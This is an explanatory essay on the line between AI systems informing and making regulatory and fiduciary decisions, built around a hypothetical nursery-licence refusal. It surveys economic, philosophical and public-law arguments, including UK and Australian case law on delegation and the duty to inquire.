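# Where the line between AI informing and deciding lies in regulatory and fiduciary decisions

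## What is the difference between informing a decision and making it?

Many decisions belong by law to a particular person or body. A statute gives a licensing officer the power to refuse a licence, a trust deed gives trustees the power to pay out money, and company law gives a board the power to run the company. Whoever holds such a power and answers for its use is the *decision-maker of record*. Decision-makers have always relied on clerks, experts and advisers, and they now also receive summaries, scores and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An adviser informs a decision by improving what the decision-maker knows, but has in effect made it if the decision-maker contributes only a signature. Much ordinary office work falls between the two.

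Suppose an official must grant or refuse a licence to run a nursery. The file contains 300 pages of inspection reports, accounts and references, plus a complaint from a former employee. An AI system reads the file and writes two pages summarising the evidence, setting out three options (grant, grant with conditions, refuse) and recommending refusal. The official reads only those two pages and signs a refusal.

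Part of what she received is *evidence synthesis*, which means selecting, summarising and weighing material for someone who will decide. The rest is a *recommendation*, an output that proposes an outcome. A score or ranking is also a recommendation if it implies an outcome. For example, ranking an applicant 41st out of 42 can imply that she should be refused, even if the output doesn't use the word "refuse".

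### The steps of a decision

The decision had about eight steps, and the AI system performed several of them, although the official's single signature makes it look like one step.

| Step | In the nursery case | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The statute asks whether the applicant is fit to care for children; the system estimates the chance of a serious breach | The system and the people who configured it |
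| Gathering evidence | The applicant and the inspectors supply the file; the system picks what reaches the summary | Mostly the system |
| Weighing it | A lapsed fire certificate counts for more than four good references | The system |
| Listing options | Three appear; a six-month trial licence does not | The system |
| Choosing | The system proposes refusal and the official goes along | Open to dispute |
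| Authorising | A signature gives the refusal legal force | The official |
| Giving reasons | A letter to the applicant repeats the summary | The official in form, the system in substance |
| Answering for the result | Someone has to defend the refusal on appeal | The official and her agency |

In a shorter list from engineering, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. These cover the middle of the table well but leave out the framing at the top, and giving reasons and answering for the decision at the bottom, which are the steps lawyers tend to care about most.

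It is easy to miss how a system frames a question. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or risk into a probability. Something similar happened in the nursery case, where a question about fitness became a question about the likelihood of a breach. An official who reads only the answer may never notice the change.

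Some steps need more judgement than others, so counting them isn't enough. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the watchdog over public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, describes a hypothetical payment scheme that depends on an applicant's age, place of residence and need. The Ombudsman sees no problem with a machine sorting people by age and address, since those questions generally have right answers. Ranking people by need involves "complex, evaluative judgment", so the decision-maker must still think for herself about the machine's score and how much weight to give it. In the nursery case, the system both found the expiry date on the fire certificate, which is like checking an age, and decided how much the lapse mattered, which is like assessing need.

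In Australian official usage, "automated decision-making" covers both informing a decision and making it. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Parliament of Australia committee report, applies the term to systems that make a decision, recommend one, guide a person through the relevant facts and law, or automate part of the fact-finding. The term therefore doesn't distinguish systems that inform from systems that decide, but its breadth does make clear that a system can fall within the category even when a human is involved. iTnews, in *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*, quotes the NSW Ombudsman's finding that agencies sometimes wrongly assume that having a human somewhere in the process excludes their system.

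### What gives a decision weight

How much the division of labour matters depends on what is at stake. A decision has regulatory weight when someone uses public power over other people. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation notes in *AI in Regulation* that regulators exercise the state's power to compel, with consequences for people's rights, safety and livelihoods. In the nursery refusal, for example, the applicant cannot apply to a different licensing office.

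Fiduciary decisions carry weight because the person making them holds a power for someone else's benefit. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a company director, must use that power loyally and carefully. A trustee choosing between one grandchild's medical bills and another's university fees is spending money he holds for the grandchildren, who had no say in which software he consults.

A decision has ethical weight when it chooses between values or affects someone's serious interests, whatever its legal form. Assessing how much care a frail older person needs is one such decision. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that the Australian Senate passed a bill requiring the aged-care assessment tool to "support, not replace" the professional judgement of human assessors; the lower house had not yet passed it. A decision can carry more than one kind of weight. For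 example, refusing the nursery is a use of public power that also involves weighing children's safety against a person's livelihood.

### Formal authority and effective influence

Economists studied this problem among people well before AI systems wrote briefings. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. They observed that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

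In their model a principal (the boss) holds formal authority and an agent (the subordinate) proposes a project. The principal studies the matter and becomes fully informed with probability *E*; the agent becomes informed with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts what the agent proposes, and she is right to, because by herself she might pick something worse. The agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

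*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what the studying costs her. The agent holds real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

The principal gains (1 − *αe*)*B* from a little more study. If the agent is a middling adviser, with *α* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5, the gain is 0.70*B*. If both numbers rise to 0.95, it falls to about 0.10*B*. So even a principal who isn't lazy has less reason to check a better adviser, and more often accepts the adviser's view without checking it.

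A principal also loses effective control when she is overloaded or rushed. With too many matters on her desk, she endorses many poor projects without wanting to, and a short deadline leaves time for only a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole mention external thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished and then usually have no choice but to accept it. The nursery official is in much the same position, because she first sees her case as a finished recommendation.

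The model applies only partly to software. Its agent has his own interests and works harder when the boss interferes less, and that extra effort is what the boss gets in exchange for losing control. An AI system doesn't work harder when the official stops checking. If anyone's effort changes, it is probably the human's. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, cites research in which an employer may hold back from delegating to a more accurate AI system because the staff would then put less effort into their own judgement. *α* is also harder to estimate, because a manager learns over years whose proposals to trust, while the official may have first used this version of the system last month.

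For AI outputs, a slightly different notion, *effective influence*, is more useful than real authority. It is how much the outcome would have differed if the output had been different or absent. These two comparisons can give different results. Without any recommendation, the nursery official might have read the file and refused anyway, but with a recommendation to grant, she would have signed that instead. Comparing with a different output seems the better way to work out who decided, because it shows whether the official's own thinking would have stopped a wrong answer.

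Measuring influence from outside is harder. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. For AI, the equivalent is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the human reviewer doesn't follow. They warn that the count is misleading when subordinates hold back proposals they know will be rejected. Similarly, a system that has learned from an official's past rulings will mostly recommend what she would have done anyway, so she will rarely override it even if it has little influence on her.

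The official in the nursery case exercised *reliance*: she accepted information or advice from another source but kept the power to decide. Nobody *delegated* anything, because delegation means passing that power to someone or something else. Reliance is normal and mostly harmless. A health minister, for example, does not test the drinking water herself. One way reliance goes wrong is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The NSW Ombudsman cites a review of Australian immigration detention cases in which staff tended to accept what they found in their computer systems even when other sources contradicted it.

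*Rubber-stamping* is approving a recommendation without examining whether it is right. A person with automation bias may read everything and still defer to the machine, whereas a person who rubber-stamps hasn't looked and may not even trust it. The NSW Ombudsman describes the incentive: an official will probably escape blame for accepting a wrong output, but probably not for wrongly overruling the machine. Office rules can strengthen this incentive. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where staff can question an AI system's proposals and a manager decides whether to adopt them with one where the same proposals become defaults that employees must justify overriding. If the nursery official has to write a page to grant the licence and nothing to refuse it, the same recommendation to refuse has more influence on the decision.

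### Three places to draw the line

The simplest way to draw the line is by who signs. Whoever holds formal authority and exercises it has made the decision, and everyone else has informed it. By this test the official refused the nursery licence, however little she read. Outsiders can apply the test, and the applicant knows whose decision to appeal against. But as Tony Bader argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a signature shows who was accountable, not who shaped the decision. The law can even make a human responsible for a choice made entirely by a machine. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), covers nominating a human decision-maker "for administrative law purposes" in statutes that authorise automated decisions.

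Judges have disagreed about whether an official act is enough to count as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, a tax officer had typed details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, sent to a taxpayer who owed about $1.16 million, stated that the tax office would accept a "payout figure" of about $839,000. He borrowed the money and paid. The officer had never considered whether to waive the remaining interest, and the tax office continued to claim it. Two of the three judges held that there was no decision to waive it, because a decision of this kind requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, it was enough that an authorised officer had sent what looked to outsiders like a decision. He added that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming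 an artefact of the past". The nursery official's refusal has a stronger claim to be a decision than the tax officer's letter, because she did mean to refuse, but the reasoning behind her conclusion was not her own.

This suggests a second way to draw the line, by asking whose judgement settled the outcome. By this test, the AI system refused the licence, because it weighed the evidence and chose the result, and the official would have signed the opposite decision just as readily. But a system can influence a decision without making it. Suppose the official had read all 300 pages and leaned towards granting the licence, but the system's point about the fire certificate changed her mind. The output would have been decisive, but the judgement would still have been hers, much as a judge persuaded by a barrister still decides the case.

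Judgement is hard to observe, so people who favour this test usually look for the conditions that make it possible. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a paper about research teams, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that human approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. European and British data protection law has a related notion, *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by a person with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. A decision without it is a *solely automated decision*. Yet the nursery official, who had the file on her desk, may have had everything she needed for such a review and used none of it. The NSW Ombudsman therefore asks both whether a process gives officials enough time and whether they take it in practice.

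The remaining candidate is answerability, which assigns the decision to whoever others can compel to explain it and answer for it. Accountability stays with the legally authorised decision-maker, as the Ministry for Regulation insists, and doesn't pass to the tool or its vendor. But suppose the applicant's lawyer asks why one lapsed certificate outweighed four good references. The official can only point to the summary. The system can write a reply, but no one can discipline it or hold it to what it wrote. On this test, the refusal so far has no proper maker, because the official who must answer for it can't explain it.

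Suppose that, before the appeal, she finally opens the file, works through it, concludes that refusal was right and defends every step. The decision is now hers by the answerability test, but it remains the system's by the judgement test, because her reasons played no part when she signed. Under the NSW Ombudsman's advice, she would do this work earlier. The report suggests that it is safer for the official to write the statement of reasons herself than to adopt a machine's, partly because writing it can be evidence that she reasoned her way to the result.

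## Does it change a decision's character if an AI system makes it?

Suppose that the nursery refusal was right, and that any experienced inspector who read all 300 pages would have refused too. If the AI system in effect made the decision, has the applicant lost anything? Several arguments conclude that a decision changes its character when a system makes it, even if the result is the same. The opposing view is that people object to AI decisions because they expect bad ones, so the applicant loses nothing when the decision is good. The arguments for a change in character have quite different premises, and some withstand the strongest objections much better than others.

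### Who takes the blame

The most familiar argument applies when the decision is wrong. Say the refusal closed a perfectly good nursery.

1. It is fair to blame someone for a decision only if she judged the matter herself or controlled whatever did.
2. The official didn't judge it. She signed what the system proposed.
3. The developers didn't judge it either. They built a system that handles thousands of files, and they couldn't have foreseen what it would make of this one.
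4. The system did the weighing, but blaming a system makes no sense.
5. So there is nobody whom the applicant can fairly blame.

Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, credits the term to Matthias (2004) and notes that later writers mostly apply it to bad outcomes and to complex systems in which many people each hold a little responsibility.

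Premise 2 is the weak one. The official is to blame for signing a file she could have read and didn't, even if she isn't to blame for overrating a fire certificate. There is a gap in responsibility only if she has a good excuse. According to *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), a person may accept automation because of outside pressure or because she doesn't understand what the system can do. Either might excuse her. An official who has four minutes per file and a manager who queries every departure from the recommendation has the first excuse. Naming her as the accountable person then achieves little, and may only mean that she takes the blame for a choice she never controlled. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that formal accountability gives limited assurance if the person in the role can't access the grounds for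 a decision or can't effectively intervene.

The usual proposal for closing the gap in responsibility is that the head of the agency announces beforehand that she will answer for every decision the system makes, much as an employer answers for its staff. The applicant then has someone to sue, and the minister has someone to dismiss. This settles who must pay and who must explain, but not quite who was at fault, because a person who accepts responsibility for 10,000 future refusals hasn't judged any of them.

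How much this matters depends on what the system does. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) allows machines to carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but not to make any themselves. Suppose the agency had decided that a fire certificate more than 90 days out of date always means refusal. A system that applies this rule carries out the agency's own judgement, and the agency can readily accept responsibility for the result. But if the system works out how to weigh a lapsed certificate against four good references, it is answering a question that nobody settled in advance. The agency can promise compensation for mistakes, and can be at fault for choosing a poor system, but a careful agency with a good system will sometimes produce a wrong refusal that is nobody's fault. That may be tolerable, since careful doctors also make blameless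 mistakes.

Susienka identifies a different gap, which remains even if the decision is correct. She argues that somebody has to "bear the moral weight" of a decision about something central to another person's life. Someone who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer won't pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Otherwise, she says, they are denied *recognition respect*, roughly the respect we show by taking seriously that someone is a person. The person who hands the decision over loses something too, because she stops exercising her own moral capacities. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which a human keeps nominal authority but "lacks moral connection to the result".

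Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't answer Susienka's argument, since nobody can appreciate the stakes for an applicant she has never heard of. A better reply is that human officials often don't appreciate the stakes either. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) observes that in mass systems such as welfare and criminal justice, being quickly ranked by a person may itself be an indignity. That person may dislike you, and you have to watch a powerful stranger go through your flaws. Some people would rather have the machine. So Susienka's argument shows what an attentive official can give an applicant that a system can't, but an official who clears forty files a day won't give it either.

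### Whose reasons

On one view, refused applicants are owed the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker, not just some good reasons, because only the actual reasons tell them why they lost and what they would have to rebut. The nursery official acted on the AI system's recommendation, but her letter discusses the fire certificate, which played no part in her thinking. If that view is right, the letter doesn't give the applicant the reasons owed, however sensible it is.

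I suggest that reasons an official writes after accepting an AI system's recommendation can count as reasons for the decision if writing them could have changed the result. Suppose she accepts a recommendation to refuse an application, discovers while drafting her reasons that the applicant had renewed the certificate after all, and discards the refusal.

Her reasons for any letter she does send have then passed a real check, and it is fair to call them hers. An official who would have sent the refusal whatever she found has only written a justification for a conclusion that wasn't hers, though the applicant can't tell the two letters apart.

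The main reply is that human reasons are no more faithful. Huq doubts that machines are more opaque than people, since nobody can inspect another person's mental processes and we can only guess at them. He quotes the legal scholars Fagan and Levmore, who say that the best judges often can't identify the reasons for their successes. There may be more ways to check an algorithm than a person. An investigator can run the nursery file again without the lapsed certificate and see whether the recommendation changes, but an official who reread the file would remember the first reading. These points make the reply plausible but don't establish it, because Huq doesn't measure how often officials' stated reasons match what moved them.

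Huq also points out that the state often gives no reasons. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese quotes Huq's examples of street stops by police and refusals by the US Supreme Court to hear a case. These examples are less relevant to a licence refusal, because the applicant needs reasons to prepare an appeal. Reasons are also useful even if they don't reflect how the decision was actually made. An official who writes that one lapsed certificate outweighs four good references will have to explain herself if she licenses the next applicant with the same lapse. An agency could treat a letter drafted by AI as binding in the same way, though someone there would have to read it first.

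### What makes a decision public

The official also acts in the public's name. Neli Frost (2024) argues in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* that unelected officials are entitled to do this because of how they work. They form "communities of practice", whose members exchange views and criticism with each other and with elected representatives, and draw on unwritten practical knowledge. This lets an administration keep track of what a divided public takes its own interests to be, which gives its decisions some democratic legitimacy. Frost argues that machine learning models rely on a kind of knowledge that largely doesn't fit with these exchanges, so decisions that incorporate them have an "impoverished publicness". Frost expects this problem to persist even if engineers fix bias and opacity.

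In the nursery agency, a colleague might know that the local fire authority is six months behind with its renewals. An official could learn this by discussing the case with that colleague over lunch, but not by reading a two-page summary if the delay isn't in the file.

The argument's strength depends partly on how often officials have such lunches. Frost draws on empirical work about how administrations operate, but Coglianese describes overloaded bureaucracies that treat people coldly and impersonally, and an official working alone from a checklist has little part in a community. Staff can also argue about an AI recommendation as they would about a colleague's draft. Frost's concern covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so it doesn't really depend on who made a particular decision. A summary could do as much damage as a recommendation if it stopped officials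 from discussing cases with their colleagues.

Others rule out delegation for certain uses of public power. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need contextual moral judgement. For these decisions, it requires a human to be present in the act of deciding, however capable the system is.

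Pope Leo XIV took a similar position when he addressed AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, one of his five points was that "certain decisions must never be delegated". He mentioned target lists and border control databases, which can reduce a person to "a mere data point". But for decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he asked for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This is a weaker demand than a ban on delegation, because someone can oversee a decision without making it. Anyone who doesn't already accept such a list will also want to know why these decisions belong on it, which brings in the earlier arguments about responsibility and the later ones about values.

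### Loyalty without commitments

Trustees and directors raise a further difficulty because they owe loyalty. The loyalty that a trustee owes the grandchildren looks like a settled commitment to put them first even when other interests compete. An AI system, the argument goes, has no commitments. It may arrive at the payment that a loyal trustee would have made, but only in the way that a vending machine gives the right change without being honest. Pope Leo made a broader claim in May 2026, writing in posts reported by TheWrap (2026) that AI systems do not know "from within" what friendship or responsibility mean. Susienka's account of roles supports a similar conclusion. It holds that a doctor's duties to a patient come from their relationship, and that the doctor can fail in those duties by passing the judgement on, even if the answer is right. A trustee stands in a similar relationship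 to the grandchildren.

One could answer that beneficiaries need a trustee to act properly, whether or not he cares about them. A trustee who dislikes his grandchildren is still doing his job if he spends the fund scrupulously on them, and adoring them would not excuse borrowing from it. An AI system's lack of interests may be an advantage, because it has no personal use for the money.

People choose what an AI system aims at. Susienka gives the example of a bank's credit system whose designers mainly want to avoid risky loans, even if it turns away some safe borrowers. They put protecting the bank ahead of judging each borrower accurately. A trustee who relied on a tool like that would bring the bank's priorities into the trust. A system also works from whatever information it receives, whereas we expect a loyal trustee to notice, for example, that one grandchild has stopped answering letters.

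So the argument may show that an AI system can't be a fiduciary, but it doesn't rule out a fiduciary using one. The trustee can supply the loyalty himself by finding out whose aims the system serves and rejecting its answer when the grandchildren need something else. How far the law lets him rely on it is a separate question.

### Facts and values

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, argues that machines should produce only descriptive outputs and leave evaluation to people. A system looking at a photograph might label what it shows as "man" and "black bag", which are descriptions. It might also label the man "suspicious", a *thick* evaluative term that mixes description with a verdict, or "bad", a *thin* term that is nearly all verdict. Under Robbins's proposal, a machine could report that someone is alone and loitering, and a person would decide whether that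 is suspicious. Otherwise, he argues, people lose control over which facts count as grounds for a judgement.

In a later article, *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), Robbins gives four reasons why machines shouldn't make evaluative judgments: nobody can test how well an evaluative output works, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, they shouldn't be in a position to change our values, and they can't supply the considerations that would justify a verdict. The nursery case illustrates the first reason. An agency can check a forecast of breaches against what later happens at a hundred similar nurseries, but no later event will show that a risk was "unacceptable". The last reason needs restating because language models now write out considerations on request, though it is still doubtful whether those considerations produced the verdict.

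"Unacceptable risk" is a good test of the distinction, because it mixes a fact with a value. Let *p* be the chance of a serious breach, *H* the harm if the agency licenses a nursery that goes on to have one, and *L* the harm if it refuses a nursery that would have been fine. Refusal does less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

The risk at which a nursery should be refused a licence depends on how much worse a breach is than a needless refusal. If a breach is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and a nursery with a 4% chance of a breach gets its licence. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2%, and the same nursery is refused. A system that reports an "unacceptable risk" therefore applies some such ratio, explicitly or implicitly. Robbins would have the system report the 4% and leave the official to decide whether that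 risk is acceptable.

Even the 4% figure depends on a value judgment, because somebody had to decide what counts as a serious breach. Susienka makes the same point about AI systems in general, whose designers choose cut-offs and decide which factors to ignore. Conversely, if the agency has published a 2% threshold, "unacceptable" only means that 4% is more than 2%, and the output is descriptive despite its wording. It therefore seems better to ask who set the standard than to classify outputs by their wording. Robbins's distinction survives in that form, and it is demanding, because a recommendation to refuse is a claim about what ought to happen. A system that makes one without a human standard behind it is already evaluating.

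Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested language models' value judgements in *Who Gets the Kidney?* by asking them to choose between two patients who both needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model judged 14 such pairs 60 times, and its answers were compared with people's answers to the same pairs. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The models' rates ranged from 0.24%, or about two of 840 answers, to 6.19%.

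The models mostly made the same choice as people when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect, but often chose differently in contested cases. In another set of comparisons, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, but would sometimes choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had been seriously ill. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time.

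The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference overall. Training smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them give indecisive answers more often, but over 60% of these answers came where the person had made a choice.

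These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The 17% measures disagreement among many people, while each model figure comes from asking one model repeatedly, and a single person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that an institution that installs one model will ask it repeatedly. That seems right, but consistency also has value, since an applicant's fate shouldn't depend on which official picks up her file. The coin-flip result is more worrying for an official who relies on a recommendation. She can take hesitation as a sign that a case is close and that she should think about it herself, but these models seldom gave that sign.

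### The case for better decisions, whoever makes them

Huq's article is the fullest argument on the other side. He argues against a right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. He considers the state's use of predictive tools to give benefits to individuals or coerce them, as in welfare or bail. He begins by asking what a purely machine decision would be. People choose a system's design and training data, and other people keep it running, so a right to *some* human involvement would already be met. The right would have to require a person at a particular moment, after the system has classified somebody. Huq then asks why that moment should matter so much.

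Accuracy doesn't provide one. American due process law, as he reads it, requires procedures that keep errors at an acceptable level across many cases, and doesn't promise each person a correct result. Machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks that both can do. He cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), who found that relying on a machine's forecasts in domestic violence cases could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. He notes, though, that others doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. If a machine's errors fall more heavily on one race, returning to human judges may preserve the same inequality and increase the total number of errors.

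He is also not persuaded that people have a right to take part for its own sake, since even a criminal defendant who represents herself must do so within tight formal limits. He also rejects arguments based on the lack of individual, reasoned consideration and on wider effects on society. He concludes that people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", one that incorporates due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese goes further, suggesting that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute.

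On this view, the applicant is protected by the quality of the decision and by her ability to contest it, but the two can conflict. An essay in Psyche gives a hypothetical example in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and fallible human reviewers raise them. The appeals would then add errors, so the essay argues that review should cover a tool's overall performance as well as single cases. But a better system next year won't help an applicant who wants her licence now and whose fire certificate was valid all along. Ji therefore asks whether the person subject to a decision has the opportunity to understand and question it, as well as whether the professional using the system judges well.

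A more serious objection is that comparing error rates assumes people and machines are doing the same task. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be put into numbers, and that this changes "the nature of the decision itself". For example, a system that is better at predicting breaches isn't necessarily better at judging fitness, which is the test in the nursery statute.

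Huq concedes much of this. He would keep machines out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict, and out of those that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He was writing in 2020 about tools that learn from large numbers of past cases. Language models can now read a single unusual file, which weakens some of the technical limits he relied on, but his exception for moral judgement doesn't depend on those limits. That exception also brings him close to Robbins. If fitness to care for children is a morally charged question, both would let the system estimate the chance of a breach but want the official to decide whether to refuse the licence.

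## How far may a public official rely on an AI recommendation?

Courts have decided few cases about AI recommendations, but for most of a century they have ruled on officials who sign what somebody else prepared. They ask whether the nursery refusal was lawful, not whether it was a good decision. That depends mainly on whether the official gave away a power she had to use herself and whether she knew enough to use it. British courts rarely find that an official has given away a power if she makes the final decision, but they may prove stricter about what she needs to know.

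### Acting in a minister's name

Under the *non-delegation* principle, a person or body to whom Parliament gives a power may not normally pass it on. Parliament chose the decision-maker, and the public can hold them to account only if they actually decide. If the nursery statute names the agency's chief inspector, for example, he can't let a software supplier decide instead.

Ministers couldn't do their jobs if courts applied this rule strictly. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld an assistant secretary's requisition of a factory for the commissioners. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", so responsible officials in a department could exercise them in the minister's name. The minister still answers to Parliament for what the officials do. Illingworth explains in *Medieval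 institutions* that the official acts as the minister's *alter ego* and that the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. Strictly speaking, then, this isn't delegation.

The *Carltona* principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a junior minister's 1973 order to detain Gerry Adams without trial in Northern Ireland. The court quashed Adams's later convictions for trying to escape because the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally. It relied mainly on the wording of the legislation, but also on the gravity of detention without trial and the lack of evidence that deciding personally would have been an impossible burden. The government objects to this reading of *Carltona*. A statement published by the UK Parliament calls it "erroneous" and describes clauses in the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill that would reverse the ruling's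 effect on such orders.

In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) warns against assuming that the *Carltona* principle, which lets officials exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf, extends to automated systems. He also warns against assuming that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to software. This caution makes sense because *Carltona* depends on a chain of responsibility. A minister can instruct or discipline an official, and the official can refuse an improper instruction, but software has no similar place in the chain. Bateman, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public law by default makes a human responsible for using a statutory power, and that lawyers should therefore be sceptical of claims that such powers can be automated.

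Sales is less worried about AI that helps an "active human decision-taker". The nursery official took the final decision, but she wasn't very active in taking it.

### The last word

Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the law on delegation offers little protection against officials' reliance on AI recommendations, because courts look mainly at who made the final decision. One of his examples is a Supreme Court case about New College London. Foreign students needed a college's confirmation that it had accepted them before they could get permission to study in Britain. The court rejected the argument that this system handed the Home Secretary's power to the colleges. The confirmation was "strong but not conclusive evidence", and immigration officers kept "the last word" and refused a significant number of students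 who had one.

An AI recommendation would probably pass the same test. Butler points out that the official may have neither the time nor the expertise to question it, and may not have seen the same information, but the official still makes the final decision.

The court in effect considered an override rate when it mentioned the refusals. If immigration officers had admitted every student with a confirmation, it would have been harder to say that the officers were still making the decisions. But the court set no minimum rate, and a low rate doesn't by itself show rubber-stamping.

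A decision-maker can still rely too heavily on advice. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. He was entitled to ask for his colleague's view, but the court held that his policy left him no real discretion. Likewise, the nursery agency couldn't lawfully tell its officials to follow every recommendation. If officials followed every recommendation without being told to, an applicant would find that much harder to prove.

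Butler also criticises the courts' "all or nothing" approach. Courts tend to ask whether a decision-maker can delegate a whole power, and usually say yes, because no minister can decide thousands of cases. They seldom ask whether part of the power is important enough for a senior person to keep. With an AI system, that part might be the choice of training data, or of how many good nurseries the agency is willing to refuse to catch a bad one. Butler says ministers and civil servants generally don't specify such things, which leaves much to developers.

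In *Noon v Matthews* (2014), the High Court took a different approach. The Conservators of the River Cam had delegated prosecutions under their by-laws to a river manager. The court held that they had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves, but that the manager could then decide whether to prosecute a particular punt operator. Butler thinks a similar division could work for AI, with senior officials making the main design choices. He concedes that the line between policy and operations is blurry, and that the higher courts haven't reasoned this way. They have also been reluctant to give much independent weight to the seriousness of a decision. In *R v Skinner*, for instance, the Court of Appeal did not require the minister to approve breath-testing equipment personally, although its accuracy mattered to every motorist.

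His remaining criticism concerns private companies, which build much of the software that governments use. *Carltona* covers a department's own staff, but there is serious doubt about whether it covers contractors. An agency that let a supplier's system make final decisions would therefore take a legal risk, which it could greatly reduce by having an official approve each output, even if she contributed nothing to the decision.

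Butler concludes that adapting the doctrine would be "a tall order" for the courts alone, and suggests also looking to legislation, procurement rules and transparency requirements. He seems right about the present law, though no court has yet had to apply it to an official who approved thousands of AI recommendations without reading them. In June 2026, the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026) still put a question mark after unlawful delegation in their list of challenges for judicial review in *Decision making machines*.

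### Knowing enough to decide

An official who makes the final decision can still act unlawfully if she knows too little to make it properly. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (decided 1976, reported 1977). The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State had a statutory power to intervene if a council acted unreasonably, and he ordered this one to go ahead with the original plan.

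He lost. As Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, recounts, Lord Diplock considered two questions:

1. Had the Secretary of State asked himself the right question? He had to decide whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory.
2. Had he taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it? He knew about the teachers' threat, but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

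Lord Wilberforce added that if a judgement depends on facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist, even though only the minister may weigh them. AI summaries can get such facts wrong. If the nursery official refused the application because the summary listed a fire certificate as lapsed when the applicant had renewed it, a court might overturn the refusal, even though she honestly believed the summary.

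The duty to inquire has a fairly low minimum. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the court said that it is mainly up to the public authority to decide what to find out. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, not just because another inquiry would have been sensible. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has a wide discretion. A test such as "fit to care for children" presumably leaves more room for judgement than a rule about the number of fire exits, so a nursery official may need more information to apply it.

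### Inquiring into the system

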